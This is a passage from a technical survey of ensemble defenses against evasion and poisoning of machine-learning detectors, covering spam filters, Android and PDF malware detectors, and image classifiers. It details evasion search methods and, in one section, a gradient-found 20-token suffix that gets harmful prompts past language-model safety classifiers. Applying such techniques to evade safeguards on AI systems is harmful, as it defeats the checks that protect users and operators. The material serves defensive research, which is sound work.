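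Random subspaces should help most in this situation, and they did. With 20 members that each trained on 30% of the tests, the SVM's evenness rose from 0.147 to 0.434, and random subspace ensembles were almost always harder to evade than the single classifier. Bagging made little difference because all its members still train on the nine strong tests.

The improvement came with lower detection before any attack. That ensemble detected 96.8% of spam on average, compared with 98.3% for the single SVM, so it missed nearly twice as much.

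SpamAssassin's developers had already made a similar trade-off by adjusting the learned scores by hand, because they do not trust those scores to hold up against spammers. The resulting default scores had an evenness of 0.601, higher than any of the learned sets. Before an attack, the defaults were less accurate than the single classifiers, but they were much harder for an attacker with full knowledge to evade. Random subspace ensembles matched the defaults, and sometimes did better, when the attacker could make many changes.

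But against the attacker who picked tests in random order, the single classifiers held up better than the default scores. This makes sense because random changes rarely hit the few tests that matter to a detector with uneven weights. Even weights therefore help against attackers who know which features matter, but can be a disadvantage against attackers who don't.

### Random subspaces on Android malware

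*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) compared the approach with a more direct way to even out the weights. The experiments used Drebin, an Android malware detector that records which permissions, program calls, network addresses and other strings an app contains, and classifies the app with a linear SVM. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, and only the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features were kept.

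The ensemble combined bagging with random subspaces. It averaged 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the samples and 50% of the features. Its competitor, Sec-SVM, was a single SVM whose training algorithm kept every weight between a lower and an upper limit. The reason for the limits is a simple bound. If an attacker changes K yes-or-no features and w₍₁₎, w₍₂₎, … are the weights from largest to smallest in absolute value, then

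(drop in score) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

Each feature an attacker changes can lower the score by at most the largest weight, so limiting that weight limits the damage. On average, the largest weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

On unmodified apps, the ensemble was the most accurate of the three, catching more than 96% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the ordinary SVM's detection fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Sec-SVM also clearly outperformed the ensemble under this attack.

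Averaging members trained on random subsets reduced the largest weights, but it still left some features that an attacker was likely to change. Against the ordinary SVM, the attacker's most likely change was adding a particular call for reading text messages. Demontis and colleagues estimated its probability at about 90%, and the ensemble reduced this to 4%. But the probability that the attacker would add a certain permission for using account credentials was 66% against the ordinary SVM and 68% against the ensemble, compared with less than 0.03% against Sec-SVM.

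For a linear detector, then, random subsets even out the weights indirectly, and limiting the weights directly works better. The ensemble may still appeal to a defender concerned mainly with ordinary malware. It also did about as well as Sec-SVM on apps processed with DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code without targeting any particular detector.

### Choosing the subsets by what attackers will change

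Purely random subsets treat all features alike, although some are much easier to change than others. Chen, Hou and Ye (2017), in *SecureDroid*, designed an Android detector that draws its subsets with this in mind. Chen (2019), in *Intelligent Malware Detection Using File-to-file Relations*, describes the method in detail. Each member includes feature i with probability

P(i) = λcᵢ(1 − ρ|wᵢ|)

Here wᵢ is the feature's weight in an ordinary detector, rescaled so that its absolute value lies between 0 and 1, and cᵢ measures how hard the feature is to change. Adding a feature is usually easier than removing one, and program code is easier to change than the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The constants were λ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.8, so a feature with zero weight is five times as likely to be included as the one with the largest weight if both are equally hard to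 change.

The defender trains each new member with emphasis on the training apps that earlier members misclassified, using features that differ sufficiently from those of every earlier member. The defender keeps adding members until together they cover enough of the features. The members then vote, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

Using 8,046 apps and 926 features, Chen compared SecureDroid with an ensemble trained on purely random subsets. The table shows how both did against an attacker who changed the most informative features first. The false positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from Chen's accuracy figures, assuming the test set had the same share of malware as the whole collection.

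| Features changed | Random subsets: detection | Random subsets: false positives | SecureDroid: detection | SecureDroid: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.6% | 1% | 91.8% | 8% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 1% | 83.2% | 11% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 2% | 85.6% | 13% |
| 40 | 29.3% | 2% | 83.1% | 22% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 1% | 80.7% | 19% |

Training on random subsets gave hardly any protection against large changes. After 50 changes, the ensemble caught 16.5% of the malware, compared with 13.6% for a single ordinary detector.

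SecureDroid's detection rates were far higher, but it also flagged many more benign apps in these tests, so the gap could have been much smaller at equal false positive rates. A cruder attack, which copies features from the most similar benign app, was more effective than the main one and reduced SecureDroid's detection to 70.1% with the same number of changes. Weighting the draw by how hard each feature is to change is sensible, but these results don't show how much it helps.

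### Where even weights stop helping

Averaging linear members produces a single linear detector, so the defender can store the averaged weights and run the ensemble with no more computation than one model needs. But this also leaves the ensemble vulnerable to Lowd and Meek's query attack. The attacker may need to change more features, but learning which ones is no harder in principle. Averaging also discards the disagreement between members, which some other defenses use as a sign of evasion.

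An ensemble whose members vote, as in SecureDroid, does not reduce to one linear detector. The bound on the drop in score then applies to each member separately, and the defender can no longer determine the ensemble's resistance from one list of weights.

Evenly spread weights also protect only against attackers who have to keep the number of changes small. Suppose the features can take any value and the attacker can lower each one by a small amount ε. In the two-feature example, the scores x₁ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then both drop by ε. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) argues more generally that the right constraint on a linear detector's weights depends on the kind of evasion attack the defender expects.

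If an attacker can easily change every feature, no way of distributing weight among the features will help for long. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew only the features, had a separate collection of apps, and changed malware one feature at a time to resemble benign apps. After many changes, the malware and the benign apps had nearly the same features, so no learning algorithm could have reliably told them apart. They attributed this to the choice of features, not the learning method. In practice, making so many changes may break the malware or leave visible traces, which is why distributing weight evenly is still useful.

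### Bagging against poisoned training data

Bagging may also help against poisoning, in which the attacker plants misleading samples in the training data. Detectors that learn from data collected in operation are vulnerable because attackers produce some of that data. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011), Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued that planted samples resemble outliers, whose influence bagging can reduce. They tested the idea on a widely used spam filter and a web-attack detector, and called their preliminary results very promising.

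However, plain bagging does not keep planted samples out of the members' training data. A given sample appears in about 63% of full-size draws, and with ten planted samples, only about one draw in 22,000 would contain none of them. On average, planted samples also make up the same share of each draw as of the whole training set. The protection is stronger if the defender draws the most unusual samples less often, as the bagging study notes, but this works only if the planted samples look unusual.

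A later approach splits the training data into separate parts, say 50, instead of drawing overlapping subsets. The defender trains one member on each part and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on its content, so adding a sample does not move any others, and each planted sample can affect only one member. If the members vote 40 to 10 that a file is malicious, 14 planted samples could at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, and the file would still be blocked. This guarantee holds whatever the planted samples contain, but each member learns from only 2% of the data. The guarantee also covers only tampering with the training data, so an attacker can still evade the finished ensemble by changing the file itself.

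## Using disagreement between members to flag evasion

An ensemble that votes by majority gives a file the same label whether 51% or all of its members call it malicious. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, proposed mutual agreement analysis, which treats a narrow majority as a warning sign of possible evasion. If too many members disagree, the ensemble returns "uncertain" instead of a label.

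### A third answer

Let v be the share of members that vote malicious. The agreement between the members is

A = 2|v − 0.5|

The agreement score A is 1 if the members are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. If 80% vote malicious, A is 0.6. In most of their tests, Smutz and Stavrou required A to be at least 0.5. A file is then classified as benign if v, the share of members voting malicious, is 25% or less, malicious if v is 75% or more, and uncertain in between.

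The ensemble already counts the votes, so measuring disagreement takes almost no extra computation. Most of the added work comes from the uncertain files, which need a slower check such as running them in an isolated environment or having an analyst look at them.

If the defender blocks uncertain files, the method is equivalent to lowering the blocking threshold from half the votes to a quarter. Evans (2017), in the talk *Classifiers Under Attack*, lists this change as a possible defense under the heading "Adjust Threshold". An attacker whose file starts with every vote against it has to change 75% of the votes instead of just over 50%. This helps only if evasive files tend to get more malicious votes than benign files do.

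Ensemble members trained on random subsets of the features and samples should disagree more on evasive files than on ordinary ones. Most members vote the same way on a file that resembles the training data, because they have learned from similar examples. On an unfamiliar file, each member has to extrapolate from its own features and samples, so their votes are more likely to differ. For example, if an attacker pads a malicious PDF with fonts, which are common in harmless documents, members that rely on fonts may vote benign while members that rely on embedded scripts still vote malicious.

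Smutz and Stavrou checked the first 25 of 1,000 decision trees in one ensemble against nine kinds of attack. Nearly every tree did better than average on some attacks and worse on others, and none was consistently strong or weak.

### Ordinary PDF files

The main tests used PDFrate, a random forest that detects malicious PDFs from 202 features, such as the number of JavaScript objects. One version, Contagio, was trained on a public set of 10,000 files, and the other, University, on more than 100,000 files whose exact list is not public.

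Smutz and Stavrou ran both on 100,000 PDFs from the web and email traffic of a real network. Antivirus scans months later identified 273 of the files as malicious.

| Version | Benign files: benign / uncertain / malicious | Malicious files: benign / uncertain / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 98,076 / 1,611 / 40 | 0 / 19 / 254 |
| University | 99,217 / 455 / 55 | 0 / 0 / 273 |

The uncertain answers covered 1.6% of benign files for the Contagio version and 0.46% for the University version. They did not catch any extra malware, because a simple majority vote would also have caught all 273 malicious files, but they did reduce confident false alarms. With a majority vote, the Contagio version would have called 243 benign files malicious instead of 40.

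Malware is rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low rate of uncertain results creates a lot of work. An analyst who checked every file the Contagio version did not label benign would review 1,924 files to find the 273 malicious ones.

The uncertain rate can also show that a detector is out of date. Smutz and Stavrou's earlier report, *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (2015), tested 12,000 PDFs, half of them malicious, uploaded over a year to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The University version was uncertain about 3.7% of the files. The Contagio version, whose training data was nearly three years older, was uncertain about 18.9% of them. With a majority vote, their error rates would have been 1.9% and 18.1%. A defender could therefore have seen which version was less accurate without knowing the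 correct labels. But the Contagio version confidently labeled 14% of the malware benign, although nobody appears to have designed those files to evade PDFrate.

### Mimicry attacks on PDFrate

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate by making malicious PDFs resemble benign ones. Their tool adds fake structural markers to an unused part of the file. PDF readers ignore the markers, but PDFrate counts them. The tool creates several versions of the malicious file, each imitating a different benign file, then scores them on a local copy of PDFrate and uses the best one.

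Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attack with 100 malicious files against the Contagio version. The attacker always knew the features. An attacker who lacked the training data collected other files instead. An attacker who did not know the classifier type used an SVM in the local copy.

| What else the attacker knew | Passed a majority vote | Labeled benign | Uncertain | Labeled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
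| Nothing | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Both | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

Most of the files that would have passed a majority vote ended up as uncertain. An attacker who knew everything still got 33 of 100 files past the detector, compared with 10 or fewer for an attacker who lacked the training data or the type of classifier. When Smutz and Stavrou submitted the files from the full-knowledge attack to the University version, whose training data the attacker did not have, only 7 passed. This supports the premise that an attacker needs accurate knowledge of the detector.

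The University version also shows what different uncertain ranges would cost.

| Share of malicious votes treated as uncertain | Benign files marked uncertain | Attack files labeled benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 of 100 |
| 40–60% | 0.15% | 31 |
| 35–65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0 |

The defender would have to check fewer than one benign file in 200 to stop most of the attack files that a majority vote lets through, which makes the checks worthwhile.

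However, Šrndić and Laskov designed the attack before this defense existed. Their tool was already designed to get low scores, but it could only add material to a file and could influence only 68 of PDFrate's 202 features. Smutz and Stavrou concede that their method cannot catch strong mimicry, meaning attack files that get about as few malicious votes as benign files.

### Attacks that no member can see

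Maiorca and colleagues started with a benign PDF, rather than a malicious one, and hid malicious content in it with as few changes as possible. Smutz and Stavrou tested three kinds of files, 100 of each.

| Hidden content | Labeled benign by Contagio version | Labeled benign by University version |
|---|---|---|
| Executable program | 77 | 0 |
| Malicious PDF | 93 | 81 |
| JavaScript | 30 | 0 |

The Contagio version confidently classified 200 of the 300 files as benign. The University version did much better, but its advantage may be overstated. According to the 2015 report, its developers retrained it after Maiorca and colleagues had submitted attack files to the PDFrate website, so its training data may have included some of them.

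The malicious PDFs evaded detection because they were in a compressed part of the outer document, which PDFrate did not decompress. Every tree therefore received the features of a harmless document, and most voted benign. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file and submitted it separately, the two versions scored it 97.6% and 100%. Adding more trees would not have helped, because they would all have used the same incomplete features. Deployed systems usually unpack such files before passing them to PDFrate.

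### New families of Android malware

Smutz and Stavrou also tested whether disagreement reveals malware unlike anything in the training data. They used the Drebin collection of Android apps but replaced Drebin's linear SVM with a random forest of 1,000 trees using 891 features. For each of 20 malware families, they trained the forest without that family's apps and tested it on them.

On average, the forest marked 75.2% of a new family as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious, while the original SVM detected 50.6%. But the forest also marked about 4.9% of benign apps as uncertain or malicious, while the SVM wrongly flagged about 1%. Some of the improvement must come from the forest's lower threshold.

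Two families remained hard to catch. The classifier could not reliably identify one of them from Drebin's features, even with training examples. The other was easy to detect after training on it, but without that training it looked too different from known malware to make the trees disagree, so unfamiliar malware does not always produce a split vote.

### Random features or random data?

A random forest varies both the training samples and the features, so the PDFrate tests do not show which matters more. To find out, Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs and tested them against another attack from Šrndić and Laskov's study. This attack follows the gradient of a single SVM's score while moving the file toward regions where benign files are common. A single SVM gave the altered files an average malicious probability of only 8.9%.

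Giving each member a random part of the data but all the features did not help. The ensemble confidently labeled every attack file benign, whether the members used 12.5% or 100% of the data. Giving each member a random subset of the features worked, but only when the subsets were the right size.

| Features per member | Benign files labeled benign | Attack files flagged, training data unknown | Attack files flagged, training data known |
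|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

Here "flagged" means classified as uncertain or malicious. The ensemble could hardly recognize benign files when the subsets were very small, and it missed nearly every attack when they were slightly larger. Smutz and Stavrou found the useful setting by testing on the attack files, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do.

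Bagging worked better for the text classifiers in Biggio and colleagues' spam experiments, but those experiments measured how many changes an attacker needed and did not test whether the ensemble members disagreed afterward.

The SVM attack also targeted a single model, not the ensemble. Smutz and Stavrou argue that such attacks become infeasible against an ensemble because it has no single predictable boundary. This claim seems too strong, because an attacker could train a smooth substitute on the ensemble's vote shares and follow the substitute's gradient.

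### Retraining on the files that caused disagreement

Uncertain files are also useful for training because they show where the detector lacks examples. Smutz and Stavrou ran the Contagio version on another 10,000 PDFs from the same network and picked out the 200 that it did not confidently classify as benign. They added these to the training data with the correct labels and retested the detector on the 100,000 files.

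The number of benign files marked uncertain fell from 1,611 to 209. Adding all 10,000 new files reduced it to 182 but required 50 times as much labeling. Retraining also left 14 of the 273 malicious files with less than half the votes against them, though all 14 were still in the uncertain range.

These gains came from ordinary traffic. Retraining on deliberate evasions can cause many more false positives. In the 2017 talk, Evans described retraining a newer version of Hidost, another PDF detector, on files that had evaded it. Its false positive rate on one benign collection rose from 0.00 to 0.30, and then to 0.53 after another round.

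The defender also needs correct labels from a source outside the ensemble. If the labels come from the ensemble's majority vote, an attacker may be able to poison the training data with files that the majority misclassifies.

### Searching for confident agreement

An attacker who knows about the uncertain range can aim for a lower score. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, developed a search that could be adapted to do this. It works as follows:

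1. Make many copies of a malicious PDF, randomly inserting, deleting or replacing objects in each. New objects come from benign PDFs.
2. Open each copy in an isolated environment to check that it still carries out the original attack.
3. Get the detector's score for each copy, and keep those that still work and have the lowest scores.
4. Change the remaining copies again, and repeat until one evades the detector.

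The search found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files, both for an open-source copy of PDFrate and for Hidost, whose developers had designed it to resist evasion. On one desktop computer, the search took less than six days for PDFrate (about 16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost. Inserting a single page was enough to get 155 of the files past PDFrate. An attacker might not need access to PDFrate, since the versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files. The versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files.

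These results do not show that mutual agreement analysis fails, because the search stopped as soon as PDFrate's score fell below 0.5. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, which Smutz and Stavrou would count as uncertain. Many of the other files may also have ended in the uncertain range, but Xu and colleagues do not report the distribution of their final scores.

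But the search could continue until the score reaches 0.25, though it would probably take longer and might fail for some files. The slides for Xu, Evans and Qi's 2016 conference talk include files that evaded PDFrate at a lower threshold, so the search could push some scores further below 0.5.

Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding the exact scores from users, which would make this search harder. However, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a search that needs only yes-or-no answers. The search makes a series of random changes to a file and finds the point where the detector starts to accept the file and the point where the file stops being malicious. If the detector accepts the file while it is still malicious, the attacker has an evasive file. Otherwise, the search continues from the most promising series. This method also evaded PDFrate for all 500 files, usually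 after three to six rounds of 20 series each. An attacker could use it against a detector with three answers by treating "uncertain" as a rejection.

*Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) combined four Android malware detectors with six ways of estimating confidence, including averaging neural networks trained from different random starting weights. Confidence estimates helped to some extent with apps from new sources or later periods, but evasion attacks could make them useless. The networks in these ensembles all used the same features, so the result does not directly contradict the SVM experiment, but it shows that members can disagree about unfamiliar apps and still agree on the wrong answer when an attacker tries to fool them.

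### Disagreement between different kinds of model

One way to seek useful disagreement is to combine models with very different designs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) examined this approach for classifiers that detect harmful prompts to language models. The attack used gradients to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that lowered one classifier's score when added to a prompt. After the attack, 49 of 100 prompts scored below that classifier's threshold of 0.5.

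Leong then compared the target's scores with those of classifiers the attacker had not targeted, and raised an alarm if the difference was larger than for 95% of clean prompts. One classifier from a different model family caught 37 of the 49 prompts, while one from the same family as the target caught 46. Flagging a prompt when either classifier raised an alarm caught 48, though this also increases false alarms.

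Across the six pairs of the four classifiers, pairs from different families showed no clear advantage. The type of pair explained only 1.1% of the variation in disagreement (p = 0.070), and the pair with the largest average disagreement was from the same family. This is only weak evidence that design does not matter, because the six pairs reused the same four models and prompts. Leong also notes that different designs may still make it harder for an attack on one model to work on another.

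Disagreement was a less reliable sign of evasion when the attacker targeted both models. In a separate test, the attacker had full access to two versions of the same model and tried to lower both scores. Of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged, 6 ended up below the threshold on both. Because both versions now classified these 6 prompts as safe, a check for disagreement could easily miss them.

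## What diversity between detectors means and how it is trained

Diversity helps against evasion when detectors fail on different attacks. Researchers also call detectors diverse when they have different designs or make different mistakes on ordinary inputs. These properties are easier to produce and measure, but the same attack can still evade detectors that have both.

### Designs, errors and failures under attack

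The word can refer to three things:

- Different designs: the detectors use different learning algorithms, features or training data.
- Different errors on ordinary inputs: they miss different malware and flag different benign files when nobody is trying to fool them.
- Different failures under attack: a change that gets a sample past one detector does not get it past another.

Suppose a defender combines a neural network with a set of decision trees. Each misses five of 100 malicious files, but no file escapes both. However, both models treat a certain copyright notice as overwhelming evidence that a program is harmless, because only harmless programs in the training data contained it. An attacker who adds the notice to all 100 files gets them all past both detectors.

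Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, produced a similar effect in real models that recognize handwritten digits. They count how many altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models, then divide by the size of the pool. If two altered images together are enough to fool 17 out of 20 models, the result is 2/20, or 0.1. If each image fools only one model, the attacker needs 17 images and the result is 17/20, or 0.85.

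Fooling a pool of models with mixed architectures and training methods took more distinct attacks than fooling less varied pools. The researchers then trained 20 models from the mixed pool on 240,000 images labeled by a single "teacher" model. Fooling 85% of the pool now took substantially fewer attacks, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. The architectures still differed, but learning from the same teacher had given the models common weaknesses.

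Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found that language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus shared more weaknesses with each other than the models they were derived from did. Malware detectors might have the same problem if their developers all take training labels from the same antivirus products, but the experiments covered only image and language models.

### Disagreement, transfer and gradient alignment

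Pairwise disagreement is the share of N inputs to which two detectors give different labels:

D(i, j) = (number of inputs where fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x)) / N

With two possible labels, two detectors disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so D cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Detectors with error rates of 1% and 2% disagree on at most 3% of inputs. Any two accurate detectors therefore look similar by this measure, even though they might behave differently under attack.

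Similarity on ordinary inputs can still help indicate whether an attack on one model will work on another. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that how well an attack transfers between linear models depends directly on how similar the models are. In an experiment with neural networks, the researchers attacked the most accurate model. From the models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data, they then selected the one that did best on the altered data. As the attack got stronger, the selected model's predictions on ordinary data matched those of the attacked model less often.

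The transfer rate measures failures under attack directly. It is the share of samples that evade detector j, among those that an attacker built against detector i and that evade i:

T(i → j) = P(sample evades j | sample evades i)

The samples should come from malware that both detectors originally caught. The rate can differ greatly between the two directions, as it did between Hidost and PDFrate.

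Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two members' gradients:

A(i, j) = (∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ) / (‖∇ℓᵢ‖ ‖∇ℓⱼ‖)

Here ℓ is the loss, which grows as a model's output gets more wrong, and ∇ℓ is its gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Alignment is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If an attacker moves a sample a small distance ε along member i's gradient, member j's loss rises by roughly ε‖∇ℓⱼ‖A(i, j). A small step against one member therefore hardly affects the other if their gradients are perpendicular. This approximation holds only very close to the original sample, and the measure doesn't work for decision trees, because their scores change in jumps.

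### How often two members fail together

The share of samples that evade both of two members is the share that evade the first, multiplied by the transfer rate, which is the fraction of those samples that also evade the second. Suppose 30% of an attacker's samples evade each member. If the failures are independent, the transfer rate is also 30%, and 30% × 30% = 9% of the samples evade both. If the transfer rate is 90%, 30% × 90% = 27% evade both.

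In the second case, a veto vote lets through 27% of the samples, compared with 30% for either member alone. The defender runs a second detector and accepts its false alarms to reduce evasion by three percentage points. A third member with the same overlap would reduce joint evasion only to 24.3%, compared with 2.7% if all three failed independently.

Under unanimity, a sample only has to beat one member, so diversity helps the attacker instead. If failures are independent, 51% of the samples pass (30% + 30% − 9%), but only 33% pass if failures overlap. Diversity helps the defender only under a rule that makes the attacker fool several members.

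This arithmetic applies to a fixed batch of samples. An attacker who can attack both members at once may keep changing a sample until it evades both, so a low transfer rate between members does not guarantee a low evasion rate for the ensemble.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

From 2019, researchers in image recognition developed ways to train networks together so that attacks on one would not work on the others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets all the networks give the right label the highest probability but separates the probabilities they give to the wrong labels. If one network's second most probable label for a picture of a dog is "cat" and another's is "truck", an attack that pushes the first network toward "cat" may not work on the second. Pang and colleagues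 chose this over training the networks to make different errors, because modern networks make few errors and forcing these apart would reduce accuracy too much.

To measure this for one image, take each member's predicted probabilities, remove the one for the true label, and rescale the rest into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

ED = det(MᵀM)

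It is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical. Training then minimizes

(sum of the members' ordinary losses) − α·H(F) − β·log(ED)

where F is the members' average prediction, H(F) is its entropy, and α and β are weights. The entropy term rewards predictions that leave some probability for the wrong labels. Without it, the best solution would put all the probability on the true label and leave nothing to spread out.

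Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew everything about the ensemble and used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image along the gradient while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. With ten steps and a limit of 1% of the pixel range, ADP raised accuracy under this attack from 23.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and training took only about 10% longer.

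ADP does not carry over directly to detectors whose only labels are "malicious" and "benign". Each input then has only one wrong label, so every member's vector is the number 1 and the determinant is always 0. The method needs at least one more label than there are members, so it might suit a classifier that sorts malware into many families.

### Training members on each other's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each network to resist what fools the others. For each training image x, their method picks an unrelated image xₛ with label yₛ and alters it slightly, so that member j responds to it almost as it does to x:

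x′ⱼ = the image z that minimizes ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with z within ε of xₛ at every pixel

Here fⱼ is the output of one of member j's internal layers. A person would still see xₛ, but member j will probably classify the result as x, so the image captures one of j's weaknesses. The other members then train on such images with the label a person would give. Member i minimizes the sum of its losses on the images made from every other member:

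Σ ℓᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ), over all j ≠ i

In DVERGE, the ensemble members take turns training, so each keeps adapting to the current weaknesses of the others. Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on attacks against itself, which tends to reduce its accuracy on unaltered data. A DVERGE member can keep its weaknesses as long as the other members do not share them.

In an ensemble of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. An earlier method by Kariyappa and Qureshi reduces gradient alignment, but two of the three networks trained with it still shared more than 80% of their failures.

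But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's accuracy remained quite low against an attacker with full access to it. Each network still had weaknesses, and an attack on the whole ensemble could exploit several at once. Adding adversarial training helped but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains why low gradient alignment alone gives little protection. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at an image even though the gradients turn sharply nearby and the models' decision boundaries almost coincide. The paper proves an upper bound on how likely an attack that aims for a particular wrong label is to fool both models:

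P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓₘᵢₙ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, ℓₘᵢₙ is the smallest loss either model has for the label the attacker wants, and ε is the size of the change. B limits how long the gradients can be, β limits how quickly they can change, and S is the highest alignment at any input. Going from identical gradients (S = 1) to perpendicular ones (S = 0) only reduces the factor after εB from 2 to about 1.71. If β is large, the denominator falls to zero or below and the bound no longer applies.

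The training method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS), therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λ₁|A(i, j)| + λ₂ · max(‖∇ℓᵢ‖ + ‖∇ℓⱼ‖)

The first penalty pushes the gradients toward being perpendicular. It uses the absolute value because opposite gradients would make the models contradict each other. The second penalty shortens the gradients at the point near each training image where they are longest, which makes the models smoother.

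The same study retested the earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD. The table shows accuracy on the altered images.

| Training method | Pixel change up to 1% | Pixel change up to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's method | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without the smoothness penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

An ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack that could change pixels by up to 2%, but 0% against a 50-step attack with a 1% limit. ADP's 9.0% is also far below the 48.4% that Pang and colleagues measured with ten steps. The two studies trained their networks separately, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing with too few steps clearly can make an ensemble look much stronger than it is.

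More recent methods build on the same ideas. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a method that makes the members' internal representations less similar, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) mentions efforts to reduce training time by using faster but weaker attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) trains filters for image classifiers so that their gradients diverge, and found that images altered to fool the classifier through one filter rarely worked through another. This is a result about transfer, which DVERGE also reduced without stopping attacks on the whole ensemble.

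### DeepTrust: a cascade of dissimilar networks

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) applied the idea to Android malware. Its detector came first in the part of a 2025 competition that tested resistance to changes in an app's features. The detector uses two networks that have the same architecture but were trained differently, so their internal layers represent apps differently.

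The stronger network had intensive adversarial training, with up to 100 features changed per app. Its training labels were also softened, by averaging each true label with the score of a random forest. The weaker network had milder adversarial training and ordinary labels. An app goes through these steps:

1. If the stronger network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malicious.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, the app is malicious.
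3. Otherwise, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines whether to accept the weaker network's benign verdict.
4. If not, the stronger network decides after all, with a threshold of 0.5.

An attacker who watches the score sees the output of only one network at a time and cannot tell which. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this disrupts attacks that lower a score step by step, whereas an averaged score gives the attacker a single value to lower. The cascade's final label, though, is close to the result of a veto vote. An app passes only if it scores below 0.5 on the weaker network and below 0.78 on the stronger one, and often it must score below 0.5 on both.

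The training data were 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 10% of them malicious, described by the same kinds of features as in Drebin. The test used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. The attacker knew the features, could query the detector without limit, and could read its scores. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful changes, altered up to 25, 50 or 100 features, starting with features found in benign apps.

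| Detector | False positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Stronger network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Weaker network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Drebin's SVM | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
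| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After 100 changes, DeepTrust caught more than three times as much malware as Sec-SVM, the best of the other entries. Some of that lead may come from DeepTrust's higher false positive rate, which was just within the competition's 1% limit. The comparison with the stronger network is better evidence, because DeepTrust beat it after 50 and 100 changes while raising fewer false alarms. That network did slightly better after 25 changes, but raised too many false alarms to qualify.

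In another test, the attacker altered the apps themselves and kept only changes that still produced a valid app. DeepTrust's detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, while the next-best detector caught 35.8%. On newer apps without any attack, DeepTrust was almost as good as the best detector, Drebin's SVM.

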